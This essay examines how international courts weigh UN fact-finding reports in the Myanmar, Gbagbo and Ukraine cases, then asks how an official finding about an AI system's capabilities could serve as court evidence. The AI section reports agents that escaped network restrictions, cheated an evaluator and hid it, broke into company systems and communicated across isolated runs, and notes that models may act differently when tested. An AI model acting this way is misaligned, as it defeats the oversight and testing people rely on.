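The Court held by 11 votes to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, so at least two of the dissenters, who did not think genocide had been proved, must have joined the majority on this claim. The most likely explanation is that credible allegations are enough to require a proper investigation, whatever it finds. The Court then ordered Myanmar to investigate and to prosecute "if warranted". If this explanation is right, a report based on reasonable grounds can come close to establishing a breach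 of the duty to punish even when it falls well short of proving genocide.

### What The Gambia failed to prove

The Gambia alleged four of the five kinds of genocidal act in the Convention, and the judges did not accept all of them.

- *Measures to prevent births.* The judges reviewed Myanmar's restrictions on Rohingya marriages, births and birth certificates. They held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved that Myanmar had imposed measures intended to prevent births within the group (para 372).
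- *Deadly conditions of life.* Elmahmoud reads the judgment as rejecting this allegation as well. The Gambia had not shown that the conditions Myanmar imposed were objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* counts only one kind of act as unproved, so summaries of the judgment differ on this.
- *Incitement.* By 14 votes to 1, the judges held that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

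The failed claims show that the weight of evidence depends on what a party uses it to prove. The judges examined hate speech by Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, then the army's commander-in-chief, and by a network of military accounts on Facebook. They counted it towards genocidal intent but found that it did not establish incitement. A commander who calls a minority a threat reveals something about his attitude to it, but he incites genocide only if he calls on people to commit it. Similarly, laws that restricted Rohingya families did not prove a separate genocidal act but could still form part of the background of discrimination.

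None of this cleared Myanmar of genocide, because a state commits genocide if it carries out any one of the listed acts with the necessary intent. The judges also held, again by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined in its forces' attacks. They found by 14 votes to 1 that it had not passed the laws the Convention requires.

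The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, restore what they had lost, and pay compensation for whatever it cannot restore or replace. Myanmar has two years to tell the Court what it has restored and how much it proposes to pay. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports that the government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment". If the two states dispute compensation, the totals in the judgment will be of limited help. The Congo case showed how much a claimant can lose when it has good evidence of large-scale destruction but poor records of who owned what.

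### What this means for South Africa v. Israel

Commentators immediately began applying the ruling to Gaza. On the day of the judgment, Rose (2026) reported in *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya* that the ruling was expected to have repercussions for Israel. South Africa's case against Israel was still undecided at the time. South Africa had filed its full written case in October 2024, and the Court later gave Israel more time to reply.

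In September 2025 a Human Rights Council commission of inquiry found that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Pillay, who sat in the Myanmar case, chaired the commission. Its report came out almost a year after South Africa submitted its written case, so South Africa would have to introduce the report in a later filing.

The Myanmar judgment helps South Africa's case against Israel because a majority inferred genocidal intent from conduct, relying heavily on UN investigators and without a criminal court's findings. Martin wrote before the ruling that a relaxed standard in the Myanmar case would make a finding against Israel more likely. The Court formally kept its standard, which requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference. In practice, it seems to have been readier than in 2007 to decide that expulsion did not sufficiently explain the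 conduct.

But the two cases differ on the facts. Most of the Rohingya dead were people whom soldiers had captured or otherwise had in their power, while most deaths in Gaza, as Milanovic observes, resulted from the hostilities themselves. A military explanation is very hard to sustain when soldiers shoot captives on a riverbank. To assess an air strike that kills a family, judges need to know what the target was, what the attackers knew and what else they could have done, and the attacking state holds much of that information.

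The Court confirmed that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if it did not break the laws of war. Israel could therefore not defeat the claim merely by showing that particular strikes complied with those laws. Compliance would still be an important part of the argument, because it may bear on intent.

Deadly conditions of life are likely to matter much more in the Gaza case, where shortages of food, water and medical care are central to the accusation. If the Court follows the approach Elmahmoud describes, South Africa will have to prove that these conditions were capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the population. Aid agencies that measured malnutrition and counted deliveries may provide better evidence of this than the commission.

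Israel's lawyers will certainly notice a weakness in how the commission's report handles its standard of proof. Near the beginning, the commissioners say they are applying their usual standard of "reasonable grounds to conclude". Later they describe statements by Israeli authorities as direct evidence of genocidal intent "on the basis of fully conclusive evidence", and they find that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from Israel's conduct. They then return to reasonable grounds to conclude that Israel committed the underlying acts. A finding on reasonable grounds leaves room for other reasonable explanations, so these passages contradict each other unless the commissioners meant to use a stricter standard for intent alone.

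The commissioners probably borrowed the ICJ's language so that nobody could accuse them of ignoring its case law. They did not need to, and the borrowed phrase does not strengthen their evidence. A fuller account of the explanations they considered and why they rejected each one would have been more useful.

Some of that evidence is stronger than the Myanmar mission's was. Many of the Israeli statements are public, so the judges can read them in full instead of relying on an investigator's summary of an anonymous interview. They can decide for themselves what the statements meant and whether the speakers had any control over the war. The statements also bear directly on intent, where the Myanmar mission's evidence was weakest and the Court divided nine to six.

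## How criminal and human rights courts use inquiry reports

Courts that work quite differently from the ICJ also use UN inquiry reports. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights. Both courts describe their standard of proof as "beyond reasonable doubt". Yet ICC judges give inquiry reports little weight when deciding guilt, while the European Court relied heavily on them in 2025 when it held Russia responsible for abuses across Ukraine.

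### From opening an investigation to a conviction

ICC judges apply a stricter test at each stage of a case, and inquiry reports become less useful as the tests get stricter.

| Stage | What the judges must find | What an inquiry report can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | A reasonable basis to believe that crimes took place | Much of the material |
| Arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person is responsible | Evidence of the crimes, but seldom of who was behind them |
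| Sending the case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe that the person committed each crime charged | Background and leads |
| Conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Background, and evidence that the abuses were publicly known |

The test for a warrant has the same wording as the one most UN commissions use, "reasonable grounds to believe", but it applies to a named person. A commission may have reasonable grounds to believe that soldiers massacred villagers without having reasonable grounds to believe that a particular general was responsible. Since commissions rarely name suspects in public, prosecutors usually have to find the link between a suspect and the crime themselves.

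Inquiry reports matter most at the first stage, when judges decide whether to authorise an investigation. On 14 November 2019, ICC judges authorised one into crimes against the Rohingya. *Limitations of Using Fact-Finding Reports in Criminal Proceedings* (Jacobs, 2020) found that nearly 500 of the 775 footnotes in the prosecutor's request cited UN fact-finding or civil society reports, as did nearly half of the footnotes in the judges' decision. The judges did not explain how they had assessed the reports' reliability. The prosecutor wrote only that the sources were sufficiently reliable and credible, although an earlier request, on Afghanistan, had set out criteria for assessing sources.

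Relying this heavily on reports is defensible so early in a case, because no suspect faces prison yet and a prosecutor who needed first-hand proof would have to investigate before getting permission to do so. The lack of explanation is harder to defend, since a few pages on method would have been enough.

### The Gbagbo decision

Judges expect much more once there is a suspect. Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, was charged with crimes against humanity over the violence that followed the country's 2010 election. The prosecutor had to prove an attack on a civilian population as well as individual crimes. She relied on 45 incidents to prove the attack, but charged Gbagbo over only four of them.

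In the International Criminal Court's *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013), two of the three judges declined to send the case to trial on the evidence presented. They found that most of the incidents were supported only by anonymous hearsay from NGO reports, UN reports and press articles. Hearsay is a second-hand account, and here neither the judges nor the defence knew the original source.

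When a source was anonymous, the defence could not investigate it and the judges could not tell how far to trust it. The judges added that some generic information about the source would not necessarily solve the problem. They also could not tell whether two anonymous accounts came from independent sources, and said they were not allowed to speculate. In exceptional cases the sources' independence might be apparent, but even then the judges would be extremely cautious.

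The judges were most concerned about sources whom nobody involved in the case could question. They were more tolerant of anonymous witnesses whom the prosecutor's team had interviewed, because judges know who those witnesses are and can expect to hear them at trial. A report's unnamed source stays unknown unless the prosecutor investigates further.

The accounts of many incidents also lacked detail. The judges wanted to know at least which group the attackers belonged to and what political, ethnic, religious or national allegiance the victims had, or seemed to have. Without this information, they could not tell whether the attackers were carrying out a policy. They required the prosecutor to prove each incident to the same standard as every other fact in the case.

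The ICC's approach is far stricter than the ICJ's in the Congo case, where the judges inferred large-scale killing from reports that agreed with one another and declined to rule on single incidents. It can leave good evidence of a pattern unused, but the ICC judges had no way to check whether these accounts were independent of one another.

Because earlier ICC decisions might have seemed more lenient, the judges gave the prosecutor until mid-November 2013 to file more evidence instead of dismissing the case. The presiding judge, Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi, dissented. The case eventually went to trial, and the trial judges acquitted Gbagbo in 2019.

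Much of the criticism was of the prosecutor for relying too heavily on reports, rather than of the reports themselves. Her investigation should have been largely complete by this stage, and the judges said that NGO reports and press articles could not be presented as "the fruits of a full and proper investigation".

### What reports prove at trial

Unlike ICJ judges, ICC judges may exclude a document from a trial. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the International Criminal Court (2017) weighed a document's relevance and evidentiary value against any harm it might do to a fair trial. The court made only a preliminary assessment, so a report can be admitted and still carry little weight in the judgment.

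Jacobs quotes two ICC judgments from 2012 that show why. In the Ngudjolo case, the judges noted that human rights investigators do not follow the rules of a criminal investigation. They prepare reports without an opposing side, mostly from oral testimony, and remove the names of their sources. In the Lubanga case, the judges recalled the evidence of a prosecution investigator, who thought that humanitarian groups' inquiries were closer to general journalism than to legal investigation. He was comparing their work with his own team's, which is a reason to treat his opinion with some care.

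A court can also use a report without relying on it as true. Jean-Pierre Bemba, the rebel leader in the Congo case, later stood trial at the ICC. International Justice Monitor's *Judges Admit NGO Reports into Evidence Against Bemba* (2013) describes how Judge Ozaki found three reports of low value because nothing guaranteed the reliability of their sources. She still accepted BBC, Amnesty International and FIDH reports that predated the charges, because they could help to show that crimes by Bemba's troops in 2001 had been widely reported. Such coverage matters because a commander's guilt can depend on what he knew or should have known. Anonymous sources don't prevent this use, since the court only needs to decide whether the reports existed and whether he was likely to have heard of them.

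Prosecutors need a great deal of evidence beyond inquiry reports to prove the crimes themselves. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025) reports 174 witnesses and nearly 20,000 exhibits in one recent trial.

### Jacobs's reasons for caution

Jacobs, a trial lawyer at the ICC, argues that evidence that nobody can test has little or no value in a criminal court. Commissions rarely explain in their reports how they found witnesses, and often do not say whether a witness saw the events or only heard about them. He points out that commissions could usually give this information without revealing names.

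He also worries about false corroboration, and cites Eva Buzo's account of the early investigations in the Rohingya camps at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. Teams came for one or two weeks, often did three to five interviews a day, and hired local fixers from the same small pool for $100 to $200 a day. The early reports kept covering the same three to five areas, and 19 different interviews turned out to be with one person.

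This is a strong reason not to treat those early reports as independent of each other. It counts less against the UN mission, which interviewed hundreds of people in five countries, though some of them may have spoken to other groups first.

A satellite image of a burnt village can support an account of arson even if the source is anonymous, so Jacobs goes too far when he says that anonymous hearsay is fundamentally impossible to corroborate. The Gbagbo judges did not make that claim. They questioned using one anonymous account to support another.

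Jacobs's objection to legal labels is more convincing. A commission that has spoken only to victims seldom knows what the target of an attack was and what the attackers intended, and it needs to know both to decide that the attack was a war crime. Judges can ignore a label such as "genocide", but by then it may have influenced which evidence the prosecutor looked for. Gbagbo's lawyers argued from the start that the prosecutor had taken part of her account of the crisis directly from human rights reports. When the court acquitted him, Judge Geoffrey Henderson wrote that the prosecutor seemed to have presented "a rather one-sided version" of events.

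### Reports as leads

The usual reply to Jacobs is that a report can be useful without being evidence in a trial, because investigators can use it to find evidence. The Gbagbo decision contains an example. After refusing to give UN reports much weight as proof, the judges asked the prosecutor for forensic or other evidence of who had fired on a women's march and shelled the Abobo district of Abidjan in March 2011. In a footnote, they referred her to a UN human rights report from that June, which they believed dealt with the question.

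In a larger example, a UN commission recommended in 2005 that the Security Council refer the situation in Darfur to the ICC, and the Council did so. In October 2025, the ICC convicted Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a senior commander in the Janjaweed militia. The commission had helped to start the process, but prosecutors still had to prove what Abd-Al-Rahman himself had done. The judges examined extensive testimonial, documentary and forensic evidence before convicting him, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Truth, Justice and Dignity*.

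This reply does not remove the danger of a one-sided story. If prosecutors start in the villages a report covers and use the same fixers, the first-hand witnesses they find may repeat the report's account because they were its sources. Those witnesses can at least be cross-examined. Prosecutors also need to look for people and places the report left out. The Gbagbo judges encouraged this by asking for evidence about the armed groups that had fought Gbagbo's forces.

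### The European Court and Ukraine

The European Court of Human Rights has no prosecutor to follow up leads, so it depends much more on what other people have already written. Its largest test so far has been *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). The judgment covers Russia's conduct in Ukraine from 2014 until 16 September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the Convention, and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in July 2014, which killed all 298 people on board.

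Ukraine mostly alleged *administrative practices*. To prove one, it had to show that similar violations happened repeatedly and that the authorities tolerated them. Inquiry reports are well suited to proving such a pattern.

At the admissibility stage, when the court decides whether it can hear a complaint, Ukraine needed only enough evidence for a credible initial case. For the final judgment, it needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the European Court of Human Rights (2022) had explained in its admissibility decision that it uses this phrase differently from national courts. It rules on state responsibility, not criminal guilt. How sure it must be depends on the facts, the kind of allegation and the right at stake, and strong inferences that point the same way can be enough.

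In that decision, the court also explained how it weighs reports. It considers whether the author is independent, reliable and objective, how serious the investigation was, and whether other sources agree. It also asks whether the author had people in the country, while accepting that nobody may be able to investigate close to the fighting. The court warned that many reports of the same fact can all come from one source. This list is longer than the ICJ's three factors but much the same in substance.

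In 2025 the judges applied this approach to two new groups of reports:

- *The UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine.* The Human Rights Council created this body in March 2022. Its members and staff visited Ukraine many times, interviewed hundreds of people, and inspected graves, places of detention and remnants of weapons. They reported facts when they had reasonable grounds to conclude that events had happened as described. The judges gave "significant weight" to the factual reporting but treated the legal conclusions with some caution, because the commission's job was to find facts and gather evidence.
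- *Expert missions of the OSCE.* Two of the missions reported a fact only if at least two credible primary sources had independently confirmed it. The judges gave the factual reporting "substantial weight". They were readier to consider the experts' legal conclusions, because the experts were lawyers whose mandate was to report on violations of the laws of war.

NGO reports counted too. ZMINA, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, found references to four of its own reports in the judgment.

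While it was still taking part, Russia complained about the standard of proof the UN human rights office used. The judges said in 2022 that they did not need to settle this, because they would apply their own standard to the facts in the UN reports rather than adopt the UN's conclusions. This is a good answer to the argument Myanmar later made at the ICJ, provided that the judges do re-examine the facts.

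The judges were less careful about corroboration. The first OSCE mission did not visit Ukraine and drew partly on contacts at other organisations, including the UN human rights office, so agreement between its report and that office's reports may prove little. The judges described how the mission had worked but did not mention this problem when they explained the weight they gave the OSCE reports.

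### What the judges inferred from Russia's absence

Russia stopped replying to the court in March 2022. Its last submissions were a video and a two-page letter, which asserted without evidence that its forces were attacking only military targets. It filed no defence on the merits and sent nobody to the hearing in June 2024.

Even earlier, Russia had been evasive. It would not say whether Igor Girkin, a leading separatist in eastern Ukraine, had worked for Russian intelligence. When the judges asked about talks over the Ukrainian army's retreat from the town of Ilovaisk, it replied that it "cannot comment". It also withheld other material on national security grounds. The court does not accept that excuse if a state could have blacked out the sensitive passages or supplied a summary. Since 2023 it has also had a special procedure for highly sensitive documents.

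Under the court's rules, judges may draw inferences when a party withholds information or does not take part. They first need other evidence that supports the allegation, so a state does not lose just because it stays away. The court has also shifted the burden of proof to a state once the applicant made a credible initial case, much as Becker proposes for the ICJ.

The judges drew a broad inference of this kind in the ruling on Ukrainian children. Ukraine alleged a continuous practice of moving children to Russia from 2014 to 2022. The evidence included three groups of children whom separatists took across the border in the summer of 2014, and many more children moved in 2022. The judges thought Russia needed to explain this evidence, and it did not. They found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that the pattern was continuous over all eight years, despite breaks between the transfers.

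The judges considered a defence that Russia could have raised. Russian officials had said publicly that they were rescuing children from a war zone. The laws of war allow an occupying power to evacuate civilians, but only temporarily, and only within the occupied territory unless that is impossible. The occupier also may not change the children's personal status. Russia had taken the children to its own territory, made it easier to give them Russian nationality and allowed Russian families to adopt many of them. The judges could therefore reject the evacuation argument without knowing the circumstances of every child.

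Building a defence for an absent state is fair, but it works better for legal arguments than for facts. The judges could look up the rules on evacuation, but they had no way of knowing which incidents in a UN report Russian records might have disproved. Russia has little right to complain about this, but because it was absent, nobody tested the reports as Myanmar's lawyers tested those of the UN mission.

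The judges also noted that Russia had created this difficulty itself by keeping independent monitors out of occupied territory. In 2024, by contrast, the ICJ had treated the UN monitors' lack of access to Crimea as a weakness in their statistics.

Ukraine also had more success with its discrimination claims than it had at the ICJ, because the European Convention covers political opinion as well as national origin. The judges found discrimination on both grounds.

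### Why the courts differ

A court can hold a state responsible without proving which individuals were guilty. In the case of Flight MH17, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022 and acquitted a fourth. The international team investigating the crash had also been looking for the missile's crew and the people who supplied the weapon, but it suspended its work in 2023 because its evidence was not conclusive enough and the rest was in Russia. The European Court of Human Rights still unanimously held Russia responsible, which it could do without identifying the person who fired the missile.

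The consequences also differ. An ICC conviction can lead to life imprisonment, whereas the European Court can order a state to pay compensation or release detainees but cannot imprison anyone.

A defendant at the ICC has the right to question the witnesses against him, and anonymous reports make this impossible. He may also stay silent, and the judges may not count his silence as evidence of guilt. A state before the European Court, however, must help the judges establish the facts, and Russia's refusal to do so was itself a breach of the Convention. The finding about the children depended partly on Russia's failure to explain itself, so a criminal court could not have reasoned the same way about an accused official.

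This difference makes sense because a government usually holds the relevant evidence, such as its army's orders, patrol logs and prison records, and can produce it if a report is wrong. A former president detained in The Hague may have no access to that evidence, especially if his rivals now run the country, so it would be unfair to hold gaps in the record against him.

The ICJ resembles the European Court in most of these respects, since it judges states and expects them to co-operate. Staker therefore made the wrong comparison when he asked whether any national court would convict someone on the Myanmar mission's anonymous evidence. But his question is still partly relevant in a genocide case, where the ICJ requires almost as much certainty as a criminal court does.

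## Could a finding about an AI system be used before a stricter court?

Inquiry bodies have so far reported on what people did, but a future one might report on what an AI system can do. A *trigger finding* is an official finding that an AI system or training run has met a condition that obliges someone to halt or limit it. International judges could weigh such a finding much as the ICJ weighed the Myanmar mission's reports. As of December 2026, no worldwide treaty sets a danger threshold for AI models or obliges states to stop a model that crosses one.

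### What exists in December 2026

The European Union comes closest. Under its AI Act (2024), a panel of independent scientists can send regulators a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The European Commission can then investigate and make the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and the developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. But the Act covers only models on the EU market, and it does not give outside states a right to sue. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves each state to decide whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

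The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot make a trigger finding. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members summarise existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs when needed. Their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and military AI is outside their mandate. The resolution gives them no power to inspect a model, demand documents or question a developer. They do have some independence because, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), their findings need no UN approval.

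The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, was about a real incident. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It reviewed options for governments, made no recommendations, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. A court could use the brief to find the original sources but would then want to read them, because the panel had added analysis rather than first-hand evidence.

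In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accused the panel of treating the incident mainly as a failure of the model's alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight. The dispute resembles arguments about intent in genocide cases, where people can accept the same events and explain them differently. The explanation would matter in court, because a state is more clearly at fault for letting a company ignore basic security than for failing to foresee a new kind of technical fault.

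The Security Council could act on a trigger finding, since it can order states to deal with a threat to international peace. But the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto such an order. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which doesn't require any state's consent but is not binding.

The ICJ can issue a binding judgment only if both states have consented. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, make general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, or join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes there. The Gambia relied on such a clause in the Genocide Convention. Two states that had made general declarations could perhaps bring a dispute about AI to the Court without a special treaty, because the Court held in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other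 states' rights. Such a case would be hard to win before any harm had occurred.

### A made-up case

Suppose States A and B have joined a treaty that requires each to halt any AI model on its territory that it knows, or should know, can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Under the treaty, a network is well-defended if a security team is watching it, and a model can break in if it succeeds in at least half of its attempts. The threshold applies to the model with its safeguards switched off, because thieves who copied the model could remove them.

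A company in State A trains a powerful new model. The treaty's expert commission tests it and reports reasonable grounds to believe that the model has crossed the threshold. State A disagrees and lets the company continue, so State B sues at the ICJ under the treaty's disputes clause.

State B must prove that the model crossed the threshold, that State A knew or should have known this, and that State A failed to halt the model. Nobody disputes the failure to act. The commission's report helps State B prove knowledge even if the judges doubt the tests, because State A cannot say that nobody warned it. Ukraine's diplomatic notes had a similar effect in its case against Russia. The main dispute is whether the model's capabilities crossed the threshold.

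### Who the commissioners are

The judges would give the commission credit for independence if neither state controlled it and its members had no stake in the result. The UN panel's rules are a reasonable model. They require candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so once appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

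Investigators of an AI system need to be independent of its developer as well as of governments, because many of the people who can test advanced models have worked for the developers or need their permission to run the tests. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, which removes one conflict of interest. But Anthropic supplied much of the information, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

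A developer has more reason to soften a report than to make its model sound dangerous. If a report is still alarming after the developer has edited it, judges can treat it much like an admission. A reassuring report deserves more caution. Judges could settle much of the doubt by asking for the first draft. The same reasoning made the Porter Commission's findings against Uganda more believable than its finding that cleared Uganda's government.

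A court would probably trust a government testing institute's results less if that government were suing than if the dispute were between two other countries. This would apply to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British state.

### How they tested the model

AISI's latest work shows how much a stricter court would focus on process. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to break, without human help, into *Zero Energy*, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the network's design.

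AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and had not planted any route into the network. AISI also disclosed a setup error, which gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. If State B used this test to prove its case, its value would depend on the claim:

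| Claim | What the test contributes | Weight a court could give it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can get through this network unaided | Success in 12 runs out of 12 | High, once a retest rules out the setup error as the cause |
| It is much more capable at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model | The older model failed every attempt | High |
| It can break into a network that a security team is watching | Nobody was watching | Low |
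| Members of the public can use it for this | The safeguards were off | None |

The made-up treaty covers only networks with a security team, so even this result would not be enough for State B to prove its case. AISI's earlier cyber ranges had the same limitation. AISI has acknowledged that they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

The number of runs does help with the treaty's other requirement. A model that succeeded only half the time would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the judges could be nearly certain that this model's success rate on that network was above half. But this assumes that the runs were independent. If the same setup error helped the model in every run, repeating the test would not remove it, just as interviewing more villagers through the same bad interpreter would not correct the interpreter's mistakes.

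The runs can also affect each other. In the incident the UN panel studied, agents communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during external cyber evaluations, including some that AISI was running. The judges would therefore want logs showing that each run started afresh and that the model had no outside help.

AISI's openness about its setup error should count in its favour, because the judges now know exactly what to check. A tester can fix the network and run the same model again, whereas nobody can repeat the attack on Min Gyi to see whether a witness misunderstood what happened. The ICJ could have its own expert run the new test. If the model still gets in, the error no longer matters, and if it fails, State B loses its best evidence before anyone has relied on it.

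### When a model fails the test

State A would probably answer with tests of its own in which the model failed. These would usually deserve less weight than successes, because a model may fail for reasons other than lacking the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools, or something about the setup may have revealed that it was a test and changed how the model behaved.

Suppose that a model with the dangerous ability would still fail State A's test 30% of the time, for one of the last two reasons, while a model without the ability would fail 99% of the time. If the probability that the model has the ability starts at 50%, one success raises it to about 99%, while one failure lowers it only to about 23%. More failures would lower it further only if each had a separate cause. If the model behaves differently whenever it runs in State A's test environment, a hundred failures are hardly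 stronger evidence than one.

Even good evaluators have trouble showing that a model cannot do something. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The evaluators still thought the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, but said a more confident judgment would need more time, tests and information from the developer. Judges should treat a report like this as evidence of what METR found, not as proof that the model is safe. If the treaty's drafters want developers to bear the burden of proving safety, they need to say so in the treaty, because a court could hardly infer that burden from a duty to halt dangerous models.

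### Whether it is the same model

Testers can easily obtain contemporaneous evidence about a model because they can record everything as it happens. Identifying what they tested is harder. AISI, for example, ran its tests between 10 and 13 November 2026 on a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that predated the public release. If State A's company had trained its model further between the commission's test and the release, its lawyers could say that the finding described a different system.

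The commission can record a *cryptographic hash* of the model it tested, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later expert can then use the hash to confirm that a preserved copy is identical. The report should also record the software and tools around the model, which the hash doesn't cover. A new tool can make an unchanged model more capable.

Memories fade and graves decay, but a properly stored AI model will do much the same things in ten years, so a court could have it tested again. The judges in the Congo case could not re-examine the war this way in 2022, and the case would have gone very differently if they could. The models in use will change quickly, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI *time horizons* are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase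 in a year. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A final judgment could still establish that State A had broken the treaty, but it would come much too late to control the risk from the newest models.

### Getting at the evidence

A private company owns much of the best evidence about a model, including the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's controls, so it is reasonable to keep them secret, as it is with witnesses' names, though for different reasons.

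METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence secrecy can keep out of a published report. METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were aimed at information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also disclosed that redactions had been made and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

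A court couldn't simply adopt conclusions that rest on missing pages. The table would let the judges ask State A for the specific items that matter instead of everything the company has. A summary that didn't mention the redacted evidence would be much less useful to a judge, though it would look stronger to a casual reader.

Testers do not always need a model's weights. They can send it tasks over a connection and see what it does, as METR did with Mythos 5.1 over ten business days. But the company could then supply a weaker or altered version. In a serious dispute, the judges' expert could work on the company's premises, confirm the model's hash and run the tests on an isolated machine. State A's lawyers could then question the expert about the method without State B receiving the model.

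If State A refused even that, the refusal would be fairly strong evidence against it, since the usual excuse about trade secrets would hardly apply. Refusing to hand over the weights themselves would be much weaker evidence, because almost any state would refuse.

### Corroboration and admissions

A second evaluator, Irregular, used different tasks to test GPT-6 Astra, the slightly older OpenAI model that had also solved AISI's network. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy challenges, Astra's rate was 63% and Sol's was 14%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

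This supports AISI's finding of a large increase in ability better than a second run of AISI's own test would, because a flaw in one set of tasks is unlikely to appear in the other. It also gives State A an argument, because a model that fails every Elite challenge might well fail against an alert security team.

If five institutes all ran the same public benchmark, a scoring mistake or a leak of the answers into the model's training data would affect all five results, so they would count as one source. The same is true of a developer's benchmark scores and an outside evaluation based on them.

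Developers also publish admissions, which are much rarer in atrocity cases. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. The rating is useful evidence, but it is less clearly against OpenAI's interest than it looks, because a company may want customers and investors to know how powerful its product is. OpenAI's admission that models got outside their testing boundaries is more persuasive, because it would attract hardly any buyers.

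A company's admission is also not an admission by its government. State A could say that the company exaggerated or misunderstood its own tests. Under the criteria in Armed Activities, statements against interest are most valuable when they come from people who represent the state. A memo in which State A's regulator agreed with the company would therefore be stronger evidence for State B than the company's announcement.

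### A threshold that judges can apply

Whether a stricter court could use a finding about an AI system depends largely on what the treaty requires the commission to measure. In Ukraine v. Russia, the judges decided that weapons were not "funds", so evidence of arms deliveries did not help Ukraine. If a treaty defines an AI threshold badly, a commission's findings could be unhelpful for a similar reason.

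Testers can easily measure *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text, but predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable. A developer could train a model by trial and error to be good at breaking into networks without improving its text prediction, so a dangerous model could stay within a limit based on perplexity.

If a treaty set its limit in terms of perplexity, State B could prove a breach fairly easily without showing that the model was dangerous. It might then win cases about harmless models and lose cases about dangerous ones. A limit based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but a breach would be harder to prove.

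Time horizons fall in between. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the differences between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

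The longest horizon METR reported for public models was 27 hours. If the same factor applied to that estimate, the true figure could be between about 12 and 62 hours. State B could convince a court that capabilities were growing very fast, but it could not use that estimate to show that a model had crossed a 24-hour limit. The reanalysis also used METR's own data, so it checks the calculation but is not a second measurement.

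The most worrying abilities may be the hardest to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update includes tasks that require judgment, such as designing new evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Results on such tasks depend partly on who is marking, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a research plan is good. They would rarely disagree about whether a model got into a network. A treaty with several thresholds could attach automatic duties to the checkable ones and leave the rest to a commission's reasoned opinion.

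### How sure the judges would have to be

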